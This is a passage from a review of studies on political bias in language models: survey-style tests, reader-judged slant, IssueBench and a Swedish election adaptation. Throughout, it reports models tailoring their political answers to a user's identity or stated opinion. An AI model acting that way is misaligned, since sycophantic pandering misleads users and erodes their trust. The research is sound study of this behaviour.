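Törnberg and Schimmel took the 30 most divisive survey questions and asked the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear", and then asked for the models' own answer. When the asker was not identified, the models picked the Democrat-coded answer 75% of the time and the Republican-coded one 11% of the time. They picked the Democrat-coded answer 87% of the time when the asker was identified as progressive and 19% when the asker was identified as conservative. The experiment supports the claims that the models lean left by default and that they accommodate an identified asker. It is harder to establish what they expect of an unidentified one.

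Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to describe the person most likely to be asking. Of 353 descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. That is a sensible guess, since few other people ask a chatbot to reply with a single letter. They add that the public often sees academics as left-leaning. But on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models' imagined asker averaged 3.9, close to the midpoint. It is odd, then, that the models expected the asker to want the Democrats' answer three times out of four.

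A model's lean may shape which answer it predicts the asker wants. People who find an answer obviously right often assume that the questioner wants to hear it, and a left-leaning model might produce the same pattern. This cannot be the full explanation, because the predicted answer changed sharply when the asker was a conservative. But asking for a model's own answer and its prediction in one reply does not show which depends on the other. A model's statements about itself are also weak evidence of how it reached its answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept this and treat the reports only as evidence of how the models interpreted the prompt.

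Törnberg and Schimmel ran a better test, asking the same 30 questions with someone else in place of the imagined researcher. If the models' answers lean left mainly because they are tailored to an academic, they should move well to the right for an ordinary member of the public. The table shows how far each model's answers were from the Democrats' answers, so a higher number generally means a position further to the right.

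| Model | Nobody named | Progressive Democrat | "Ordinary American" | Conservative Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.258 | 0.173 | 0.324 | 0.675 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.297 | 0.189 | 0.272 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4o | 0.276 | 0.188 | 0.296 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.315 | 0.816 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.313 | 0.222 | 0.307 | 0.653 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.216 | 0.168 | 0.225 | 0.748 |

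The models' answers shifted by only 0.035 on average when the person asking was an ordinary American, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican, and GPT-5 accounts for about two-thirds of the smaller shift. The shift was similar for a retiree filling in a postal survey (0.032) and almost zero for a student doing civics homework. These figures are rough because they come from 30 questions, but they suggest that pleasing an imagined academic explains little of the default lean in most of these models. It may explain more of it in GPT-5.

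When the asker was introduced as a university researcher who audits AI, no model's results on the 500 questions changed by more than five points. A change this small would be expected if the models had already assumed a researcher was asking, but also if they ignored the introduction.

Törnberg and Schimmel's conclusion is more cautious than their title. They consider the baseline lean real but claim that it depends on context, and the answers to the conservative Republican are enough to show this. They do not claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, which they think would be hard even to define.

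### Interviewers and their effects

Survey researchers have known for decades that people also adjust their answers to the person asking, and they call this an interviewer effect. Törnberg and Schimmel cite research by Barbara Anderson, Brian Silver and Paul Abramson on how the interviewer's race affected Black Americans' answers to questions about race. One remedy is to vary the interviewers and measure how the answers differ, and Törnberg and Schimmel recommend the same for language models.

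The comparison is limited because it's not clear that a model has an underlying opinion that it would express more freely elsewhere. We usually assume that a voter who softens an opinion to be polite to an interviewer does have one, and would express it more freely in the voting booth, for instance. A model's answer to an unnamed asker is not obviously more sincere than its answer to a Republican, and real users might see both. Survey researchers treat the interviewer effect as an error to remove, but in a study of a chatbot that millions of people use, it is part of the behavior being measured.

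### Identity and stated opinion

"As a conservative Republican" describes the person asking but doesn't give their opinion on the question. Real users often give their opinion too, or only their opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated identity from opinion in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both sides, such as one about a minimum-wage rise that increased pay by 20% but led 12% of small businesses to move away. They asked 13 models to comment on each item under four conditions: with a description of the user's political type, a first-person argument for one side, both, or neither. Three models, two of which were among the 13 tested, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

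All 13 models shifted towards the views typical of the user's group, even though the user had said nothing about the issue. This study supports Törnberg and Schimmel's main finding with written comments instead of multiple-choice answers, but the asymmetry was much smaller than in theirs. The largest swings, by Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, were about 9 points to the right and 7 to the left.

Models that shifted more in response to a user's identity tended to shift less in response to a stated opinion. Fu and colleagues measured the gap between each model's comments for the right and for the left. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15.8 points when the user's identity differed and −5.2 when the stated opinion differed, so it argued against the opinion it was given. Llama 3.3 70B had gaps of 4.6 and 10.3. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two gaps was −0.76. A test based only on stated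 opinions would have made Kimi look resistant to pressure, but it still moved 6.9 points to the right when a user described as a committed conservative argued for the left-wing side.

When the prompt included both an identity and an opinion, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, which was less than the sum of the separate shifts (6.6 to 10.5 points). The effect of identity was also less visible in the text. The judges found that the share of comments omitting one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28% when the user stated an opinion, but only to 20% when the prompt gave an identity. A reader who sees a single comment may therefore miss accommodation to the user's identity.

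The study did not completely separate identity from opinion. The identity description for "Faith and Flag Conservatives", for example, mentions their views on abortion, same-sex marriage and Donald Trump. The prompt also told the model that it was writing for a user with the described background, which invites some tailoring. In a check on 100 of the comments, the judges' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63). The exact ranking of the models is uncertain, but Fu and colleagues give good reason to think that accommodating a user's identity differs from accommodating their opinions.

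Users can reveal their politics without stating them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models pairs of questions that asked the same underlying thing but swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The swap reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2% for three closed models. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok also adapted to users during longer conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, although the simulated users never stated their ideology. According to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026), the accumulated context of long conversations can also make models adapt to users.

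Models seem especially likely to side with users who argue a case. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) classed Llama 4 Maverick as sycophantic on 34% of 38 topics when the user asked direct questions, and on 95% when the user argued. Outside American politics, Soares and colleagues found that models shifted towards the declared ideology of Brazilian users. Soares told Agência FAPESP, the news service of the foundation that funded the work, that tying answers to facts might reduce the effect but is difficult on topics without a consensus.

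### What to report instead of a single score

Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that researchers vary the asker and report how the result changes. For GPT-5, one row of the table above is more informative than a single score. The distance between its answers and the Democrats' answers was 0.172 when no asker was named, almost the same with a progressive asker, 0.315 with an ordinary American and 0.816 with a conservative Republican. Researchers should make the left and right cues equally explicit, and should test the asker's identity and stated opinion separately, since one does not predict the other.

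A report should also give both how far a model moved and where it ended up. Bućan and colleagues add that stronger cues do not always produce larger shifts. Five of their seven models gave less left-wing economic answers in a radical left-wing role than in a milder one, so a test that uses only one cue strength could miss how far a model can move.

Studies should also report missing and neutral answers. Without a role, the share of neutral answers in Bućan and colleagues' test ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 82% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues got usable answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for only 59% of the prompts with a biography, and the model failed to answer conservative users more often than liberal ones. Dropping the missing answers would hide this difference in how the model treats the two groups.

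Even an average over many askers would not show whether a model gives balanced answers. Suppose one model gives everyone a balanced answer, while another gives Democrats the Democratic answer and Republicans the Republican one. If half the askers belong to each party, both models average out to the centre, although the second has not given anyone a balanced answer.

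## Slant as readers see it: the study of eight companies' models

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University showed Americans what language models write about contentious political questions and asked whether they saw a slant, and in which direction. Their study, published in May 2025, therefore measures perceived slant. The researchers did not have to decide in advance which answers count as left, as someone writing a political quiz must, but their results depend on who the readers are and what they are given to read.

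### Thirty questions and 10,007 readers

According to Harrison, Hall complains that political quizzes do not resemble the way people use chatbots. The researchers wanted answers closer to those an ordinary user would see, so they put 30 questions to 24 models and collected prose answers. The models came from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The topics included transgender rights, school vouchers, birthright citizenship, gun control, defunding the police, and whether Europe and Russia are allies of the United States. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, gives the wording of two of the questions. One asks whether the federal minimum wage should be "significantly increased or remain at its current level", and the other whether the country should or should not enact additional tariffs on foreign goods. Neither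 hints at the asker's politics, so these are default prompts. They invite the model to pick one of two options and leave out others, such as a small rise in the minimum wage or no minimum wage at all. Unlike a quiz, though, they let the model discuss both sides or decline to choose.

The researchers removed the models' names and showed the answers side by side, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Without the names, knowing that Grok is Elon Musk's chatbot could not affect a reader's judgment. The 10,007 participants made 180,126 judgments, or 18 each. The researchers also asked participants what else they would ask a chatbot and added some of their suggestions to the study.

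### From pairs of answers to a score

Grimmer described the procedure in Fox Business's *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Readers compared two answers and said which was more biased, or whether both or neither were biased, and then said which way the bias leaned.

The scale has a zero because readers could answer "neither" if they saw no slant, and had to name a direction if they did see one. A model scores zero if readers see no slant in its answers, or if they see slants to the left and to the right equally often. If the researchers had asked only which of two answers was further left, they could have ranked the 24 models, but the ranking would have looked the same whether all the models were on the left or all on the right.

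The last step, as Hall describes it in *AI's Political Architecture*, is to average the readers' evaluations. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and a negative score means a slant towards the Democrats. The simplest way to get such a score is to count each verdict of "left" as −1, "right" as +1 and "no slant" as 0. On that coding, −0.17 means that for every 100 verdicts, "left" outnumbered "right" by 17.

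Very different verdicts can produce a score of −0.17. Perhaps 17 readers in 100 saw a left slant and the other 83 saw none, or perhaps 50 saw a left slant, 33 a right slant and 17 none. In the second case, most readers think the answer is slanted but disagree about the direction. Grimmer says the team can also calculate the share of a model's responses that readers find biased, which would distinguish the two cases. In either case, −0.17 is far from −1, which a model would get only if every reader saw a left slant in every answer.

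Showing answers in pairs makes it easier to notice what one of them leaves out. Someone reading a short text on the death penalty might not notice that it omits the argument about deterrence until a second text mentions it. But the other answer in the pair may also affect the verdict. A mildly left-wing text can look neutral next to a strongly left-wing one, and a reader asked which of the two is *more* biased may not criticise the milder one. If most of the models in the pool lean left, the milder ones would look closer to the centre than they would on their own.

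### How the counts fit together

Both Democratic and Republican readers saw a left slant in nearly all of the models' answers on 18 of the 30 questions. Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's, and the weakest in Google's. Press reports and the researchers' own summaries give several other figures, some of which seem to contradict each other.

The topic counts are the easiest figures to confuse, because some describe a single model and another describes almost all of them. Fox Business reports that readers saw o3 as left-slanted on 27 topics and unslanted on three. They saw Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged −0.02, as left-slanted on six topics, right-slanted on three and unslanted on 21. The 18 questions are those on which readers saw almost every model as left-slanted. Since they saw Gemini 2.5 Pro that way on only six topics, it must have been an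 exception on at least 12 of the 18.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also write that "one widely used model" leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics, but their summary doesn't name it. The model is probably not o3, because OpenAI introduced o3 to paying customers only in April 2025, and it had little time to become widely used before the study appeared in May. The figures of 24 and 27 therefore most likely belong to different models.

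All of these counts depend on sample size. Spread evenly, 180,126 judgments come to about 250 for each model on each topic. If half the readers see a slant in an answer, an average of 250 verdicts has a margin of error of roughly ±0.09, so a perceived slant of −0.05 on a single topic would be indistinguishable from none. A finding of "no slant" on 21 topics therefore probably means that any slant was too small for the sample to detect. With ten times as many readers judging the same texts, some of those topics would probably have counted as left or right. The average score does not shift systematically with sample size, so it is the better figure for comparing models.

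Fox Business reports that every model was at least slightly on the left, while Harrison reports that the models from Google and DeepSeek were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The margin of error also explains this difference, because an average of −0.02 is left of zero but so small that it could easily be chance.

The results for each party are harder to reconcile with the combined results, which were neutral for Google and DeepSeek. Harrison writes that Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven. If so, Republicans saw a slant in both Google's and DeepSeek's models, and Democrats saw one in at least one of the two. But if both parties had seen a left slant in a company's models, combining their answers should have made that slant more certain. Either the party counts include slants too small to distinguish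 from zero, or Democrats saw one company's models as slightly right-wing, which offset the Republicans' answers. The count of seven is therefore weaker evidence that the parties agree than it seems, at least for the models nearest the centre. The parties clearly agree about OpenAI and xAI, which both put at the top of the list.

The average perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, and the scores of the two models above differ by a factor of more than eight. Neither ratio means much, because the smaller score is so close to zero. Halving Google's average, a change well within the margin of error, would raise the company ratio from four to eight. It is safer to say that readers saw a modest left slant in OpenAI's models and hardly any in Google's.

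### Grok in the rerun

The researchers repeated the study with the major models released by late summer 2025. Readers again placed all of them except Gemini on the left. This time they perceived the strongest slant in Grok, which Musk had promised to make politically neutral. Republicans saw more left slant than independents and Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in three of the five models for which Hall shows results by party.

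Grok's result is surprising because the New York Times analysis and Grok's Political Compass scores both pointed to a move to the right at around the same time. But a model can move right and still rise to the top of the list if its competitors move further right. OpenAI's newer models may have become less slanted than the ones readers judged in the spring. The tests also used different questions, and a quiz records which option a model picks, while readers react to the reasons it gives.

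Hall wanted to rule out what he calls "a weird statistical artifact", so he asked Grok a few policy questions himself. He considers its answers typical of the American left. He describes this check as quick and dirty, and he did not use the study's wording, so it adds little to the judgments of thousands of readers.

### One question and three verdicts

On the death penalty, for example, readers placed the answer from Alibaba's model well to the left. It argued for abolition, partly on the grounds that an execution leaves no second chance. Readers scored the answer from Google's Gemini as neutral and the one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted.

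Harrison quotes another answer from Google's model, written after the researchers told it to be neutral. The answer gave strong arguments for each side, acknowledged uncertainty, and ended with the observation that there was "no widespread consensus" and that the states were divided. Someone who disagrees with the position in Alibaba's answer would find Google's much easier to accept, because it describes what other people think about the death penalty. But it doesn't answer the question, which was what the country *should* do.

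These verdicts are evidence that the method works. If Americans had just assumed that AI is left-wing, they would have put all three answers on the left, but they told the answers apart without knowing which company's model had written each one. They also reported a slant to the right for Gemini 2.5 Pro on three topics. The method even gave a result for Gemini, which had refused every question on the quizzes that Brookings gave it. No one can score a quiz if the model won't choose an option, but people can still read the explanation it gives instead.

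### Telling the models to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested a remedy by adding a short instruction asking the models to take a neutral stance and having people judge the new answers. Readers saw less slant in these answers, rated them higher in quality, trusted them more and were more likely to say they would consider using the model. The perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who had seen the most to begin with. In their later summary, the researchers mention greater interest in using the models only for Republicans, and call the increase modest.

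The instruction made the models use words such as "balance", "complex", "careful" and "sides" more often, and the researchers think this is why readers saw less slant. But a text can use these words and still take a side, as in "This is a complex issue that deserves careful consideration, but the death penalty should be abolished." If the instruction mostly added such phrases, it would have made the text sound more neutral without making its arguments more balanced.

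There is some reason to suspect this. When Debevc and colleagues told a model to answer a quiz as a centrist, its answers became much less emphatic but pointed left almost as often as before. But Google's neutral answer on the death penalty contained good arguments for both sides, so the instruction can improve the content too. To find out how much of the effect comes from tone, researchers could add the cautious words to the original answers without changing the arguments, and see whether readers' verdicts change.

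The experiment shows that a company could reduce the perceived slant with a sentence in the system prompt. This makes it harder to argue that companies can't control how their models come across, but it doesn't show whether they intended the slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that they were studying how users perceive the models by default, not the companies' motives. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not designed "to push particular viewpoints" and that users can adjust it to their own preferences.

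### Do people want unslanted answers?

In the rerun, Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers without a slant much higher than slanted ones. Republicans did rate right-slanted answers higher than the other two groups did, and Democrats did the same for left-slanted ones. Hall concludes that Americans do not, on the whole, want an AI that echoes their views.

That conclusion needs some care, because the same readers judged both the slant and the quality of an answer. People who dislike a text, perhaps because it is badly written, may be quicker to call it slanted, so the perceived slant may not have caused the low ratings. The neutral-instruction experiment is better evidence, because the researchers changed the answers and the ratings went up. But an answer that presents both sides also contains more information, and readers may have liked it for that reason.

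People also choose differently when they pick a chatbot than when they rate a text. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), participants chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot to help them check headlines. Most liberals (88.8%) and three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. This does not contradict Hall's finding, because participants were not offered a neutral chatbot. The results suggest that when no neutral chatbot is available, most people want one from their own side, and that liberals are especially reluctant to use one from the other side.

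This matters because some people see competing partisan chatbots as the solution. Several participants at a conference Hall convened in March 2025 expected a market of models with different political values, according to the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre that hosted it. Hall sees the appeal, since no single company would dictate values to everyone, but he doubts that it is good for people to use an AI that only tells them what they already believe. He and his colleagues are also wary of letting models learn from "like" buttons, because a like does not show whether the user was reacting to slant.

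### Who should judge

Companies have their own tests of political bias, most of which use a language model as the judge. Hall objects that a model may share the leanings it is supposed to detect, and that the public is unlikely to trust a company that grades itself. (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, whose models were in the study, though he says this work is unrelated.) When the study tested models as judges, they were poor at predicting whether a person would see a slant in another model's answer.

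This is a good reason to ask people, at least if the aim is to learn what they perceive, but it does not show that they are right where they differ from the models. A human reader may miss a subtle omission that careful analysis would find, or object to a statement only because it is unwelcome.

Partisans tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This could explain why Republicans see more left slant than Democrats in the same answers. But it cannot explain why Democrats see a left slant at all, because the effect should make them see neutral answers as tilted to the right and underestimate any left slant. Their agreement that the answers lean left is the best evidence in the study that the slant is in the text and not only in the readers.

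However, a Democrat who calls an answer left-slanted may not mean that it is unfair. Alibaba's answer on the death penalty plainly takes the side that more Democrats than Republicans take, and a Democrat can recognise this and still think the answer is good. Democrats and Republicans may therefore agree on which way an answer leans but disagree about whether that is a fault.

The hostile media effect makes the size of the slant uncertain. If Republicans exaggerate it and Democrats play it down, the average depends on the proportion of each in the sample. The results for each party are therefore more informative than a single score.

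### The choice of topics

A model's average score depends on the list of topics, which the researchers mostly chose. If readers had scored o3 at zero on the three topics where they saw no slant, its average on the other 27 would be about −0.19. On a list in which half of the topics were like those three, o3 would score about −0.09 without any change in its answers. Adding questions that respondents suggested makes the list less arbitrary, but it doesn't settle how much weight tariffs should have compared with transgender rights.

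Some topics also don't divide neatly into left and right. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Schaul's later test for the Washington Post, which reused the study's questions, for treating as right-wing some positions that most Republicans reject, such as that Russia is an ally of the United States. A model that denies this has not said anything distinctively left-wing. The objection has less force against the original study, which did not label answers as left-wing or right-wing in advance. Readers who thought the denial was common sense could say they saw no slant, though they may still have associated the question with one party, and the order of two names in a headline can be enough to prompt that association.

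Whether a company's models come out as neutral also depends on the list of questions. DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral on 30 questions about American politics. But speakers at the Hoover conference pointed out that the models are reluctant to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre or the mass detention of Uyghurs, which the Chinese government does not want them to discuss. The models would be unlikely to come out as neutral on a test made up of such questions.

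### An American centre

Zero on the scale is the point at which American readers, as a group, see no slant. A sample of Germans would probably have put it elsewhere, and might not have seen an argument against capital punishment as partisan. It is also not quite clear which Americans the zero represents. Shibu describes the participants in the first study as people who used AI, which not all Americans did in 2025, while Hall describes the sample as representative of Americans.

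The zero point can also move over time. At the conference, Westwood called political neutrality in technology "a moving target" because perceptions of slant vary with the reader's ideology and the topic. They presumably vary with the news too. As support for the death penalty falls, an argument for abolition may come to look less partisan, and a model's score would then change even if the model did not. Hall accepts this and thinks companies should adjust their models as norms change. That is a reasonable aim for a product that needs its users' trust, but it would be a strange one for a reference work, which should stay accurate whatever its readers come to believe.

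### What readers cannot judge

Hall concedes that an answer can seem neutral and be wrong, or seem slanted and be right. The researchers argue that this did not drive their results, because most of their topics depend on values. But a company that used perceived slant as its only guide could end up with a model that avoids stating facts. Hall gives an example from February 2024, when someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. It replied that both were bad and that everyone had to decide for themselves. Google soon fixed the problem. Hall thinks a model should lay out the competing positions when a question depends on values or the evidence is mixed, and say so plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that deciding which questions belong in which group is enormously difficult.

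Hall also concedes that neutrality can favour the status quo. If a model gives equally good arguments for keeping and for abolishing the death penalty, the reader has no reason to want the law changed, which a committed abolitionist would see as a political result. He calls neutrality "not a panacea" and advises companies to decide which of their values are not negotiable.

Perceived slant also does not measure influence. At the same conference, Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington presented an experiment in which 300 people talked to models with different political leanings without being told of those leanings. The slanted models changed some participants' minds on certain issues. A slant that readers notice may make them more sceptical, while one they miss would barely affect a perceived-slant score but could still persuade them.

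Finally, readers in the study judged answers to a stranger's question, while a chatbot may tailor its answers to a user's earlier conversations. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit designed to capture this tailoring. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. The answers are much closer to what voters see. But the Princeton team had two AI models rate them for slant, from −3 for the Democratic side to +3 for the Republican side, instead of using human judges, the distinctive feature of the Stanford-Dartmouth study.

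Hall says that surveys as large as his are too expensive to run regularly. He suggests that companies could question small groups of users from time to time and train a model to predict users' verdicts, but he said in 2025 that no model could yet do this accurately.

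## Stance in the texts that models write

Having another language model sort a model's answers by stance (for, against or balanced) costs much less than asking thousands of people to read them. Researchers can therefore set a model millions of writing tasks instead of a few dozen questions. To work out which way the stances lean politically, they still have to compare them with what parties or voters want.

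### IssueBench

Paul Röttger, who led the 2024 critique of the Political Compass studies, went on to build the largest test of this kind, *IssueBench*, with Hinck and other colleagues (2025). They started from 1.77 million opening messages that real users had sent to chatbots. They used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,000 related to politics, grouped these by subject and drew up a list of 212 issues, from the ethics of abortion to the Yugoslav Wars.

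About 8,700 of the messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students turned them into templates by replacing the subject with a blank and deleting any words that took a side. One user, for example, had asked for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment. The template dropped Trump and the word "positive" but kept the misspelling, because real requests often contain them. The students ended up with 3,916 different templates for essays, speeches, stories, raps and other kinds of writing.

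Each issue has three framings: neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad"). Combining 212 issues, three framings and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. For their own experiments, Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates and asked each of eight models for five texts per prompt, for a total of more than 25 million texts.

Llama 3.1 70B then put each text on a five-point scale:

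1. only arguments in favour
2. mostly in favour, with a brief mention of the other side
3. neutral or balanced
4. mostly against
5. only against

Refusals formed a sixth category. The researchers compared Llama's labels with human labels for 500 texts. Llama's labels sometimes had "only" in place of "mostly", or the reverse, but almost never marked a text in favour as one against.

A model has a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts under the neutral framing fall into the same category. That category can be balanced texts, so a default stance isn't always one-sided. A model can also clearly favour one side without having a default stance. This would happen if 45% of its texts were only in favour and another 45% were mostly in favour, because neither category would reach half.

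The eight models date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. All eight had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini, the only one from OpenAI, had one on 180 of the 212 issues. It was balanced on 69, in favour on 67 and against on 44. Few people would object to some of these stances, because about 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. GPT-4o mini was consistently balanced on the ethics of abortion, but it wrote most favourably about social justice and the environment, including issues on which Americans disagree, such as gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions. The models differed little, except that Alibaba's Qwen wrote more favourably than the rest about China's political system.

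Users could usually get the opposite stance by asking for it. GPT-4o mini wrote negatively on 197 issues when told to, and positively on 167. But the more often it wrote only in favour of something by default, the less often it wrote only against it on request (a correlation of −0.65). Someone who wants an essay against gender-inclusive language is therefore more likely to get one that concedes points to the other side.

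To test whether these stances amounted to a lean, Röttger and colleagues matched 20 of the issues with yes-or-no questions on iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on policies. They scored voters' support for each policy from −1 to +1 by subtracting the share against it from the share in favour, and scored the models' texts the same way. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues. On average, the largest model of each family was about 0.3 away from Democrats and about 0.8 away from Republicans.

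The comparison has a weakness, because voters had to say yes or no while the models could write balanced texts, which count as zero. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score closest to whichever party was more divided. This difference can't explain the whole result, however. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split (−0.04), but the models scored about −0.5. On half the issues, the models took a stronger position than either party, usually a more progressive one. Röttger and colleagues caution that the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

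### The wording of a neutral request

Measuring default stances relies on the neutral framing being neutral, which is doubtful for some of the issues. Almost everyone shares the goal of "helping the homeless", for example, so a favourable essay about it is weak evidence of a model's politics.

Chalkidis (2026) measured how much such wording can affect a model's replies in *Templated or fully synthetic?*. For three policy issues and three wars, he compared templates in the style of IssueBench with requests written by Claude Opus 4.8, which was given real users' messages as examples. He sent both sets to GPT-5.4 mini, and three models from other companies rated the replies on a scale from −2 to +2. When the requests were neutral, replies to the templates were on average 0.48 points from the middle, compared with 0.07 for replies to Claude's requests.

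The gap was largest on climate change and Ukraine. When asked to write about climate change, GPT-5.4 mini scored −1.56 with the templates, near the end of the scale that favors urgent action, and −0.06 with Claude's requests. Chalkidis blames the phrase that filled the blank in the templates, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which GPT-5.4 mini seems to have treated as a statement that the problem is severe.

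The lower figure may not be the true one. Claude had instructions to make the neutral requests sound even-handed, and a model that tends to accommodate users may respond to such requests with even-handed texts. But three people who ranked the requests by realism found Claude's about as convincing as real ones, and the templates less convincing. IssueBench probably overstates how one-sided models are by default, at least on issues whose names suggest an answer.

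### The Swedish election of 2026

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study in which Röttger also took part, adapted IssueBench to Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. The researchers took 97 proposals, such as a meat tax or more wolf hunting, from three popular voting quizzes and added ten of their own, for a total of 107 issues. They translated 77 of the templates into Swedish and kept the three framings. Six models wrote one text for each combination of issue, template and framing, which made 148,302 texts, of which 1,952 were empty. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the rest on the five-point scale. The researchers had not finished checking its ratings against those of human readers when they published.

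Under the neutral framing, OpenAI's model, which the study calls GPT, had a balanced default stance on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok 4.3 was balanced on only nine issues and wrote only in favour on 50. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral were in between. No model had a default stance against any issue.

The proposals point in different political directions, so "in favour" does not mean left or right here. The models seem to argue for whatever the prompt proposes. *MillStone* (2025) reports the same habit on controversial issues, where every model that took the full test gave mostly "pro" answers. The prompts about Sweden may have encouraged it. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral request, given in English, is for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already asks for one side.

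To compare the models with the parties, the researchers converted each model's texts on an issue into an average score from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour). The voting quizzes give each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The distance between a model and a party is the gap between their scores, averaged over the 97 issues. The table shows three models, with the parties ordered from left to right.

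| Party | GPT | DeepSeek | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.78 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| Green Party | 1.61 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.52 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.56 | 1.60 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.72 | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but sometimes by a very small margin. Grok was only 0.002 further from the Moderates, the conservative party of the prime minister at the time.

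Eight parties form 28 pairs, so each model has 28 differences to test. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two would look significant by chance. Bruinsma and colleagues therefore used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-value (5% divided by 28, or about 0.18%) and loosens it step by step for the larger ones. No difference was significant after the correction. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma concluded that one cannot say the models support any party.

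That is a fair conclusion, but it doesn't prove that the models are neutral. A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the data are too noisy to reveal it. The scoring here adds a lot of noise. Since no party has a position of zero, a balanced text is always one or two points away from every party. Its distance depends only on how emphatic the party's answer was, so the Social Democrats may be "closest" mainly because they gave fewer emphatic answers. To show that a model is neutral, researchers would have to set the largest lean they would accept as neutral and show that the model's lean is smaller.

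Most of GPT's texts were balanced, so its column is a rough guide to the distances that balanced texts produce. Compared with GPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and Mistral are a little closer to the three left-wing parties and a little further from the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats. Grok is closer to those three right-wing parties and further from the Left Party and the Greens. The other four models' gaps from GPT are at most 0.11 on a scale where the largest possible distance is 4, and nobody has tested whether they exceed chance. They are still a hint of a slight left lean, which the comparison between parties was poorly suited to detect.

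Grok differs from the other models much more clearly on single issues. On whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the other five averaged −0.03. It was also more favourable to banning burqas in public and sending children to prison. Grok argues for most proposals, so its support for these is not conclusive. Two proposals about gender are better evidence because they point in opposite directions. Grok took the conservative position on both, opposing a third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly supporting repeal of the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92). The other five models supported both proposals at about +0.8, although hardly any Swedish party would want the two together.

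A model in the middle of Swedish politics may also be on the left in America. The Social Democrats want an extensive welfare state, although they have moved to the right on crime and defence. Some of the proposals build on existing public services, such as the one to subsidise dental care like other health care. The death penalty, which clearly divides American parties, is not among the 107 issues. A model could therefore express the same opinions in both countries and be centrist in one and left-wing in the other. It could instead shift towards the centre of whichever country it writes about. The results of the two studies are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

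### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

For the Washington Post's test, published in June 2026, Schaul put the questions from the study of eight companies to six models, without any personalisation. He told them to write "no more than 30 words" at a ninth-grade level (about age 14). A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Post also asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model sort those answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the share of answers in each category stayed fairly stable.

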